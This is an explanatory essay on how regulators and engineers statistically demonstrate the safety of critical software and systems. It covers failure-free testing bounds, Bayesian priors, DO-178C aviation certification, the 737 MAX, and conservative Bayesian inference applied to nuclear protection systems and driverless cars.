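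The most recent American statement is the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. It requires federal science to be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, free of conflicts of interest, and structured so that hypotheses can be falsified. These requirements match three of the four demands almost word for word but omit the rate of wrong approvals. The order also allows agencies to rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions only where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent, which makes it less favorable to caution than Stevens was in 1980. The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies including the National Institutes of Health began publishing plans for applying it that August.

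A risk model can meet the requirement on uncertainty far more easily than the one on falsifiability. An agency can state its uncertainty about the frequency of core damage by publishing the full probability distribution instead of only the mean. The estimate is hard to falsify because a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor per year predicts only about one accident a century across a hundred reactors.

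## How much safety can be shown by testing

A clean record can't prove that a system never fails, but it can rule out high failure rates, and a short calculation shows how high. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that a unit with years of service behind it is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). At a high rate, a long clean run would take a great deal of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at one chance in twenty, so they look for the rate at which the clean run had a probability of only 5%:

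e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T.

If a system runs for time T without failing, statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper limit on its failure rate, because at any higher rate it would have failed during the test more than 95% of the time. Similarly, if a system that acts only on demand handles n demands without failing, the upper limit on its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 3/n. Neither limit requires a prior. A regulator who requires a failure-free test long enough to bring the limit down to the highest rate she allows also knows one of her error rates, since a system worse than that will pass at most one time in twenty.

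*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. To lower the upper limit to that rate, testers would need three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with a single unit running day and night, or 340 years with a thousand units running in parallel. One failure in that time would raise the limit to about 4.7/T and add another two centuries to the thousand-unit test.

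The target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Testing a thousand units could demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in under two weeks, but at that rate the fleet would suffer about a thousand catastrophic failures over the same 30 years, an average of one per aircraft.

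### What a prior adds to a clean record

With the simplest prior, a flat one, a Bayesian needs exactly as many test hours as a frequentist to support the same bound on the failure rate. A flat prior treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible before the test. After T hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem turns it into the posterior density T e^(−λT). The probability that the true rate lies above some value L is then e^(−LT), and setting this to 5% gives L = 3/T, as in the frequentist calculation. The Bayesian interprets this bound differently, as a 95% degree of belief that the rate is below 3/T.

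The Bayesian can also calculate the chance that the system survives a further t hours, by averaging e^(−λt) over the posterior:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t).

An assessor who starts from a flat prior and sees a system run for some period without a failure should give only even odds that it will run for as long again without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, she should be only 50% sure of the next 1,000. To be 95% sure of them, she would need to have seen 19,000 hours without a failure.

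Littlewood and Strigini, who derive this result, prefer the Bayesian calculation because it gives the probability of the next failure, which is the event people care about. They also admit that the flat prior is unrealistic. It gives the range between 100 and 101 failures an hour as much weight as the range between zero and one, which no engineer would do for a flight computer. A more common way to represent total ignorance is to shrink both parameters of the prior towards zero. This fails when the record contains no failures, because the resulting posterior does not add up to a finite total and so cannot be used for prediction.

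Littlewood and Strigini then consider an assessor who has real confidence in the software. She wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but she can test it for only a thousand. One prior that allows this conclusion already gives the software a 45.8% chance of lasting that long. A thousand hours of testing without failure add only about four percentage points, bringing the chance to 50%. Other priors that lead to the same conclusion start even closer to 50%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that an assessor may hold such a belief, but they require it to have a scientific foundation. They find that without very strong prior beliefs, Bayesian and classical results generally agree to within a factor of ten, a difference that hardly matters when the shortfall is a factor of a million.

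### Why repairs and spare versions do not close the gap

In the same year, Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion by classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They set a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

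Butler and Finelli model software failures with a constant probability per input. Software doesn't wear out, and they note that in one sense a program is either correct or incorrect. But a faulty program fails at irregular moments, because its inputs come from a world that nobody can predict in detail.

Engineers also repair a program when it fails, so they might try to extrapolate from its improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend held perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. For the experiment's other five programs, the wait for the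 last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Testing finds the most active faults first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini show this in a command and control system, where the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

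Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate a system failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they don't, the probability could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. As with the two standby generators, the versions may fail together, but physical separation does not prevent programmers from making the same mistakes. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs, far more of the failures coincided than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly, whoever writes the program.

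A practical test also could not establish that very reliable versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would believe their system was hundreds of times safer than it was. Voting may still be worthwhile. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, report a later analysis of the Knight and Leveson data by Les Hatton, who found that three voting versions were on average five to nine times more reliable than one. Getting from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, however, requires a 10,000-fold improvement.

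Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement to something testable or no longer trying to establish it by experiment, and liked neither. Ladkin (2005) later advised engineers to stop claiming ultra-low dangerous-failure rates that they could not demonstrate.

### Does software have a failure rate at all?

Daniels and Tudor, two British software safety specialists, agree that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹, and they cite both 1993 papers in support. They object that statisticians treat each run of a program like a toss of the same coin. A program with a counter that overflows at 65,536 will work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when its record looks best. A program that mishandles 29 February could run from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, about 35,000 hours, and fail the next day. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each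 can show how one copy will behave after a month.

Peter Ladkin, a Germany-based specialist in system safety, replied that none of these examples meets the conditions for the statistical model. An assessor must first define a trial, with a known starting state and a definite outcome, and then argue that each trial is independent of earlier ones. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin 2022) uses a device that shuts down a reactor as its model case. If engineers reset all the device's memory after each use, no counter can carry over from one demand to the next. In the leap-year example, the date is an input to the program, and no number of runs on other dates justifies confidence about a date that the testers never tried.

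Tudor objected, on a mailing list for safety engineers, that software has no reliability because it is not random, even if its environment is. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, offered to refer to the reliability of software in its environment instead. That seems to settle the conceptual question, but somebody still has to decide which features of the environment matter and whether the tests reproduce them. The list of features may be short for a shutdown device, but it is long and probably incomplete for a flight-control computer. When the assessor leaves something out, a clean record usually supports a weaker claim than 3/T, so Tudor's objection further weakens the case for testing airliners to 10⁻⁹.

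Testing can show that a system meets a modest reliability target. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, give the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose software-based primary protection system had to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than one in a thousand. The target could be this modest because there was a separate hard-wired backup system. About 3,000 failure-free demands are enough to show this level of reliability with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule, and about 4,600 with 99% confidence. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that the system met the target.

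Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability only in some cases. He concludes that standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and that a manufacturer who does only what the standard requires may miss chances to reduce risk.

### How aviation certifies what it cannot test

Aviation regulators kept the numerical target for equipment failures but excluded software from it. The 10⁻⁹ requirement that Littlewood and Strigini quoted in 1993, from a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular, did not cover software faults. For hardware, engineers multiply failure rates, as with the standby generators. Two independent channels that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing during a flight will both fail on one flight in ten billion. Engineers can calculate this figure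 without testing ten billion flights, but the argument rests mostly on the channels being independent. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for electrically isolated units, but one that nobody can prove or test. The figure also covers only physical breakdown. Littlewood and Strigini point out that hardware reliability estimates traditionally ignored design errors too.

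The FAA revised this part of its rules in August 2024 with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardises the criteria manufacturers use to assess the safety of systems on transport aircraft, including flight controls and engines. According to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024), the rule mainly targets latent failures in critical systems, which are faults that stay hidden until something else goes wrong. These matter for the arithmetic above because, if one channel has already failed unnoticed, the chance of losing both is just the chance of losing the other.

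The accompanying guidance, the FAA's current advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), leaves plenty of room for opinion. It offers manufacturers acceptable ways to show compliance, but not the only ones. The FAA treats the judgement of engineers and operators as the foundation of every case a manufacturer makes. It presents the guidance as an addition to that judgement, which implies that calculations play a supporting role.

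For software, manufacturers follow DO-178C, a standard that the aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sets objectives for how developers write requirements, review code and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. The number of objectives depends on how dangerous a failure would be, with 71 at Level A, the most critical, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. The standard states that meeting a level does not assign a failure rate to the software. It gives no guidance on methods for predicting a failure rate because those methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The committee had used nearly the same words in a 1992 draft.

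An inspector can check whether a developer met each objective in DO-178C, so the standard generates a great deal of objective evidence, but only about how people wrote the software. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that regulators seemed to require a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could prove it, accept another method that was insufficient. They argued that if the 10⁻⁹ figure came from an analysis of the risk passengers should have to bear, it should apply to every cause of failure.

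Daniels and Tudor answer that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service had been lost because software developed under DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. They count about 27,000 commercial jets in service. Littlewood and Strigini agree that this record is extraordinarily impressive, but reply that appealing to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument, and a vague one. Making it properly would require showing that most systems had actually achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the standard was the reason, then estimating the chance that the standard would work for the next aircraft.

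The service record also falls short of the target. Another contributor to the mailing-list thread inferred from Boeing's accident statistics that critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had demonstrated a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Hundreds of millions of failure-free hours would give about that limit by the 3/T rule. That rate is ten times the target of 10⁻⁹, and the evidence for it came from passenger flights, so it was not available before certification.

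European regulators appear less satisfied with process evidence alone. According to Daniels and Tudor, officials of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency told a meeting that they would not accept such evidence as the only protection against a common fault that disables all flight controls. The officials cited a draft document that the agency had never formally issued.

### Correct software and the 737 MAX

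The service record covers failures to implement requirements correctly. It leaves out errors in the requirements themselves, which are the failures that have caused airliner accidents. In 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw. Its software worked as specified, but the specification allowed the ground spoilers and thrust reversers to deploy only when both main landing-gear struts carried weight. This delayed the braking and contributed to the accident.

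The Boeing 737 MAX accidents of October 2018 and March 2019 followed the same pattern. Both involved software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, which could push the aircraft's nose down. Daniels and Tudor write that the software met its requirements, but that those requirements led it to apply full nose-down trim after the failure of a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

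A safety assessment of such a system needs a failure rate for the sensor, which engineers can take from service records, and a prediction of how the pilots will respond. A sensor failure is a nuisance if they recognise the problem and counter the trim in time, but it may kill everyone on board if they don't. An analyst who classifies the failure as manageable has therefore made a judgement about how people react under stress. That classification determines how rare the failure has to be and how much redundancy the design needs, and analysts treat it as a fact in later calculations. If it is wrong, the assessment can reach the wrong conclusion even when the failure rate, say one in 100,000 hours, is accurate, and testing the software against its requirements would not reveal the error.

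### The probability that there is no fault

If process evidence says nothing about failure rates, it is puzzling that aviation software has done so well. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation. Reviewers of critical software don't expect to find faults, and if they found many they would distrust the whole development. What their work provides is confidence that there are none of a kind that could cause a catastrophe. Let p be the probability that the software has no such fault, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The probability of surviving n flights is then

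p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as the number of flights n grows, but the first does not depend on n. With p = 0.9, the chance of survival never falls below 0.9, however long the aircraft stays in service. The table compares this with the flat prior, under which the failure rate is always above zero.

| Further flights | p = 0.9, with q = 1 in 10,000 | Flat prior after 1,000 clean flights |
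|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 1% |
| 100 million | 90% | 0.001% |

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even a system with a 10⁻⁹ failure rate has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the life of an aircraft type with a fleet of 1,000. An aircraft also has more than one critical program. If ten programs each have a 99% chance of being free of faults, the chance that all ten are fault-free is only about 90%.

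Certifiers also want some assurance in case the software has a fault, which requires knowing something about q. Rushby and colleagues use the least favourable prior for q, so they don't have to justify a particular one. Even so, the thousand or so flights in a typical test programme are too few to give assurance about the hundred million or more that a successful aircraft type will make. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators in effect rely on the test flights only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and then use the experience from those months to support the next six, when the fleet is larger.

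This works because a well-hidden fault is unlikely to be dangerous in the near future. Suppose faulty software would fail once in 10,000 flights. After 30,000 clean flights, the probability that there is no fault rises from 90% to over 99%. If it would fail only once in ten million flights, 30,000 clean flights provide almost no evidence that the fault is absent, but the next 30,000 are very unlikely to trigger it either. This reasoning holds only if the software and its surroundings stay the same. The earlier record is weaker evidence for a new version or a new kind of route. The approach also relies on early passengers to help gather the evidence that protects later ones.

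Here p has to cover faults in the requirements as well as in the code. A reviewer could have been nearly certain that the trim software on the 737 MAX matched its specification, but her p would not have reflected the risk of the accidents, because the software's faults were in the specification.

### Whose probability is it?

A particular program either contains a dangerous fault or does not, so p is a degree of belief rather than a frequency. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for making safety cases more rigorous, describes confidence that a system has no faults as a subjective probability. DO-178C gives no value for it. But a certifier who approves an airliner presumably expects it to get through its first months without a catastrophic software failure, and test flights alone cannot justify that expectation. Under a flat prior, after a thousand clean flights, the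 chance of completing the next 10,000 without such a failure is only 9%. The rest of her confidence has to come from the process evidence, and if Rushby and colleagues are right about how that evidence works, she is relying on a high value of p even if she has never written one down.

She could try to derive p from how well reviewers detect faults. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that evidence supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. If faulty programs pass review as easily as good ones, passing is no evidence that a program is good. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 experiment at the University of Warwick in which researchers planted 48 errors in automotive software designs. Human reviewers, a standard tool and a tool based on mathematical proof each found all 48. By the 3/n rule, 48 detections without a miss put the upper limit on the chance of missing an error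 at about 6%, provided that planted errors resemble real ones. The proof-based tool also found a 49th error, which nobody had planted. Tudor's company makes that tool, so a regulator would want someone else to repeat the experiment. As with the valves, she would also still need to know how many programs are faulty before review.

Alternatively, p could be a frequency across many programs. Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways of measuring it. In one, researchers would ask certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met all seven objectives in one section of DO-178C, and to say how many might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. In the other, they would count how many such systems had been used without ever failing that way. The researchers would combine the results into a value of p for the whole standard, model how fleets grow, and then ask certifiers whether the finished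 account seemed plausible.

Rushby and colleagues acknowledge that both methods have weaknesses. Asking certifiers would make their probabilities explicit but would not show whether those probabilities are right. Counting systems would give a frequency that others could check, but a system that has never failed may still contain an untriggered fault. The count would also have to be large. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone who began with no opinion of it should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give a p of 0.9, but 0.99 takes 98, and each must be a comparable program that experts are willing to call free of dangerous faults.

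## Priors fixed by rule or by worst case

An applicant who chooses the prior can choose one that helps the application. A regulator can remove that freedom by fixing the prior with a formula that does not depend on anyone's beliefs about the system. Alternatively, the regulator can ask the assessor for the one or two beliefs the assessor can justify, and assume the worst about everything else.

### Uniform and Jeffreys priors

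The simplest formula is the uniform prior, which is the earlier flat prior applied to the pfd instead of an hourly failure rate. In the notation used for the valve, it is Beta(1, 1). The main alternative is the Jeffreys prior, which for a pfd is Beta(0.5, 0.5). Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, note that regulatory guidance suggests both priors.

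Suppose a protection system handles 1,000 demands without failing. The uniform prior gives a Beta(1, 1001) posterior, with a mean pfd of 1/1,002, or about 1.0 × 10⁻³. The Jeffreys prior gives Beta(0.5, 1000.5), with a mean of 0.5/1,001, or about 5.0 × 10⁻⁴. Neither calculation involves any opinion about the system, yet one answer is about twice the other, and that ratio will hold however many more demands the system handles without failing. If the regulator's limit is seven failures in 10,000 demands, the system meets it only under the Jeffreys prior.

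The choice between the two priors matters less for components that do fail, and has little effect on the final risk. If a standby generator has failed twice in 400 starts, the uniform prior gives a mean failure probability of 0.0075 and the Jeffreys prior 0.0062, against an observed rate of 0.005.

The two priors also imply different error rates. After 1,000 clean demands, the uniform prior puts the 95% limit on the pfd at 0.0030, the same as the 3/n rule. The Jeffreys prior puts it at 0.0019, but a system with that pfd would pass the test about 15% of the time. A regulator who wants to pass such a system no more than one time in twenty would therefore need a test longer than the 1,000 demands that are enough under the Jeffreys prior.

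### Why no formula is neutral on every scale

A uniform prior on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) gives a 50% probability that the system fails more often than it works, and only a 0.1% probability that the pfd is below one in a thousand. The prior is therefore less neutral than its equal weighting of all pfd values suggests.

A prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. Suppose a system faces one demand a month, and an assessor thinks in terms of the chance that it gets through a whole year without failing. If she spreads her probability evenly over that chance, her prior for the pfd is Beta(1, 12), with a mean of 1/13. Her colleague, whose prior is flat in the pfd itself, has a mean of 1/2, and the idea of neutrality gives no reason to prefer either prior.

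After a thousand demands without a failure, that disagreement nearly disappears, since the two means become 1/1,002 and 1/1,013. But the choice of prior still matters for an assessor who thinks in powers of ten, as reliability engineers usually do. If she gives equal probability to each power of ten between one in a million and one, her mean after the same test is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. If she extends the range down to one in a billion, it is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 13 times lower than the uniform prior's answer. She needs some lower limit, because without one she would be using the prior that breaks down when the record contains no failures.

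Jeffreys partly solved this problem with a rule that makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the test results would distinguish one value of the pfd from its neighbours. If one analyst applies the rule to the pfd and another applies it to the chance of a clean year, they get the same prior, so their choice of scale no longer affects the result. But the prior is still flat on only one scale, the arcsine of the square root of the pfd, and engineers don't think in that scale.

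The Jeffreys rule also makes the prior depend on the test plan. Suppose one team decides to run 1,001 demands and sees a single failure, on the last demand. Another team decides to test until the first failure, which also comes on demand 1,001. Their records are identical, but the Fisher information differs between the plans, so the first team's mean pfd is about 1.5 × 10⁻³ and the second's is about 1.0 × 10⁻³. A regulator who prescribes the rule therefore has to check the testers' original plan as well as their results.

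### Hurricane insurance

Some insurance regulators apparently do object to adjustable priors in estimates of natural disaster risk. Stephen Jewson worked for RMS, a company that builds catastrophe models for insurers. He reports in *Objective and Subjective Probabilities in Natural Hazard Risk Assessment* that some regulators require risk estimates to be as scientifically objective as possible. These regulators, he says, reject an estimate if the modeller can change the result by adjusting the prior without clear justification. Jewson doesn't name the regulators or quote their rules to support this.

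Jewson takes objectivity to mean using methods that are as non-arbitrary and non-personal as possible. He gives two widely accepted tests for an objective prior: the results should not change when the analyst transforms the parameters, and the probabilities should match observed frequencies as closely as possible. Together these tests often determine a prior. He concedes that there is no complete theory for choosing the best prior in every case, and that finding one for a complex model can become a research project in itself.

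His example is the 71 intense hurricanes that hit the United States in 114 years. That record fixes the average rate only to within about 25%, but the choice of formula for the prior hardly affects the estimate. A uniform prior on the yearly rate gives 0.632 hurricanes a year, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.627. A subjective prior could change the estimate much more. If a modeller believed the true rate was 0.5 a year and gave that belief the same weight as the 114 years of data, the estimate would fall by about 10%.

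An insurer asking a regulator to approve its premiums benefits from a high risk estimate, while a reactor's owner benefits from a low one. A fixed formula guards against bias in either direction, which probably explains part of its appeal. Insurers also need estimates for much rarer events, such as the strongest hurricanes striking one county. The record may contain no such events, and the choice between two objective formulas again changes the estimate by a factor of two.

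Jewson's objections to subjective priors are mostly practical. A modeller cannot honestly state an opinion on each of the thousands of correlations in a large model. Hurricane specialists already know the historical record, so their "prior" opinions are unlikely to be independent of the data used to update them. The same objection applies to a nuclear engineer who has read the plant's maintenance log.

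### The worst prior consistent with a stated belief

A prior set by formula ignores what the assessor knows. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) keeps the part of this knowledge that she can justify, and uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues observed in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that experts find it hard to describe their uncertainty as a complete curve, or even to give one or two points on it. They therefore ask the assessor for only one point. She states her claim, that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than some value y, and believes it with probability 1 − x, where x is her doubt.

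Infinitely many priors fit that statement. To find the worst, take first the probability 1 − x that lies between zero and y. The expected chance of failure is highest if all of it sits at the top of the range, at y. The remaining x lies somewhere between y and one, and the worst place for it is at one, which represents a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

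(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the pfd is below one in 10,000, so y = 10⁻⁴ and x = 0.01. The bound is 0.0101, about a hundred times the pfd she claimed, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Claiming one in a million with the same confidence would hardly change the bound, because it can never be lower than x.

British nuclear specialists came close to using an informal version of this argument when they licensed Sizewell B. The station's software-based protection system originally had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁴, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported that figure. Bishop and colleagues recall that at one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, so they could cautiously treat 10⁻³ as the true value. By their formula, justifying 10⁻³ this way would require 99.91% confidence in the 10⁻⁴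 claim.

In the end, regulators accepted the easier target of 10⁻³ that the hardware backup allowed. They did so before the statistical testing, based on qualitative evidence about how engineers had built and analysed the software. Bishop and colleagues say it was unclear how confident the assessor was in the accepted figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be.

### How testing changes the worst case

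The bound falls quickly once the system has been running without failures. A system that fails every time could not have passed even one demand, so the doubtful probability x can no longer sit at one. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior still has only two points, with 1 − x at y and x at some higher value z. After n demands without failure, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of failure on the next one as

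h(z) = [y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx].

The assessor then chooses the z that maximizes h(z). This worst z is an intermediate value, because the clean record makes a very high z implausible and a z close to y adds little to h(z). For y = 10⁻⁴, x = 0.01 and n = 1,000, it is about 0.0011, or one failure in 900 demands. A system with that failure rate has about a one-in-three chance of passing the test. Putting this z into the formula gives a bound of about 1.04 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 0.0101 before testing.

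When x is small, the bound is close to y + 0.37x/n, so ten times as many failure-free demands cut the amount that doubt adds to the bound to a tenth. The table shows the expected number of failures in 10,000 demands under four priors. In both CBI columns, the assessor claims at most one failure.

| Demands without failure | Uniform | Jeffreys | CBI, 10% doubt | CBI, 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
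| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,001 | 101 |
| 100 | 98 | 50 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 1.004 |

After 1,000 demands, CBI gives a failure rate about ten times lower than the uniform prior does, even though it is meant to be conservative. This is because the CBI assessor began 99% sure that the pfd was below one in 10,000, while the uniform prior gives that only a 0.01% probability. CBI is conservative about whatever the assessor did not specify, but it uses her values of x and y as given.

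The last row shows the opposite weakness, which is that the CBI bound never falls below y, however long the clean record grows, because the worst prior puts no probability below y. Bishop and colleagues consider this too harsh, since most people would eventually take a very long clean record as evidence of a very low pfd. The assessor could add a second, stricter claim, but experts are known to be poor at judging such small probabilities.

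Bishop and colleagues think she would find it easier to give a probability that the software has no faults, based on a simple design and a mathematical proof of correctness. Suppose 90 of her 99 percentage points of confidence are for a fault-free system. Before any testing, the bound is still about 0.01, because her confidence in a fault-free system does not reduce her 1% of doubt. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the bound falls to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, well below her original claim.

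### How far must a driverless car go?

Zhao and colleagues applied CBI to autonomous vehicles and compared their results with those of a widely cited RAND Corporation study. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND study used classical statistics to calculate that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. This calculation is another application of the 3/n rule.

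In the CBI version, the manufacturer aims for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. The assessor assigns a probability θ that the car meets this goal, based perhaps on simulations and on a simple, separately verified safety system that can stop the car. The car needs only 69 million miles without a death if she is 90% sure, but 476 million if she is 10% sure.

These figures come from another worst case with two points. The probability θ sits exactly at the manufacturer's goal, ε, and the rest sits just above the human rate, p, where miles without a death are least able to rule it out. For 95% confidence, the odds that the car is safe enough must reach 19 to 1, which takes

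n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε) miles.

An assessor who starts at 90% already has odds of 9 to 1, so the miles only have to slightly more than double those odds. One who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, almost the same as in the RAND study. For one who starts at 95%, the formula returns zero miles, so a manufacturer who could persuade the regulator to accept that starting figure would not have to test on the road.

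The results change sharply when the record includes deaths. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a fleet with 43 deaths would need to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. Classical statistics requires about 5 billion miles, the uniform and Jeffreys priors about 6.4 billion and 6.3 billion, and CBI with 90% initial confidence 79 billion. They defend the 79 billion figure on public safety grounds, because CBI excludes optimistic assumptions hidden in the shape of a prior.

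Much of the increase, though, comes from another number the assessor has to supply, the lowest death rate a car could possibly achieve, given that tyres burst and engines fail. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Once people have died, the worst-case prior puts the confident 90% of her belief at the floor, where 43 deaths would be almost impossible, so the record lowers her confidence most. If the floor were one death in 10¹² miles, the same formula would require about 45 billion miles instead of 79 billion. If the manufacturer that had driven 69 million miles without a death then had one, it would need about 1.6 billion miles in total, with the original floor, to regain 95% confidence that its cars match human drivers.

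Manufacturers also update their software, so the assessor has to decide whether the old miles still count. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If she is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million, which is more than twice what the old version needed from the start. She had 90% confidence that the old version met the manufacturer's goal, but she is less sure how the new one compares, and the old version's miles can't remove that doubt.

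### A worst case for one question only

Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is the worst by every measure. The prior that gives the highest expected failure rate may overstate the probability of meeting a limit, and the prior that gives the lowest probability of meeting the limit may understate the expected failure rate.

The protection system shows how large the error can be. After 1,000 clean demands, the prior that maximised the chance of failure on the next demand put its doubtful 1% at a pfd of about one in 900. Suppose the regulator instead asks how likely the pfd is to be above two in 10,000. If the assessor reuses the same prior, she answers 0.37%. The worst-case prior for this question puts the doubtful 1% just above two in 10,000, where 1,000 clean demands are only weak evidence against it, and gives 0.91%. She would have understated the probability by more than half while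 believing she had been as cautious as possible.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, likewise call CBI's conservatism relative rather than absolute. They also derive the worst-case prior for estimating the chance that a system handles its next m demands without failing. With a uniform prior, an assessor needs to see 4,602 demands handled without failure to be 99% sure that the next 46 will be too.

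Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this uniform prior gives to three ranges of the pfd, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and assume the worst case within each range. The requirement rises to 46,861 demands. The assessor holds the same beliefs about the three ranges in both cases, so the increase of some 42,000 demands comes from no longer assuming the uniform prior's smooth shape.

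A failure during testing can make the method unusable. If the assessor has stated only one claim and one level of doubt, the worst prior after a single failure puts all the probability she gave the claim on a pfd of zero, which the failure rules out. The only possibility left is that the system practically always fails, and no number of later successes can restore her confidence in the claim. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result is correct given how little she has said. To avoid it, she needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect, which is awkward to look for.

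### Doubt about the safety claim itself

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the same arithmetic to the approval of new systems. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough assessments were badly wrong. Its example is an aircraft whose makers claim a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion flights. Suppose the regulator is 99% sure of this claim, and sure that the rate is no worse than one in a thousand if the claim is false. The worst-case chance of an accident on the next flight is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. It would still be about one in 100,000 if the makers proved an even lower rate with the same confidence.

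Experience improves the bound, but slowly. If an assessor is 80% confident in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁵, she needs about 1,000 accident-free demands before she can support a bound of 10⁻⁴. This calculation depends heavily on the 80%, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims have been wrong, and by how much.

Regulators can also reduce the early risk by asking for a backup claim. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that safety analyses often contain material that would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. For example, a manufacturer might argue that even if its main figure is wrong, other facts about the design support a weaker one. Strigini thinks regulators are right to welcome such claims.

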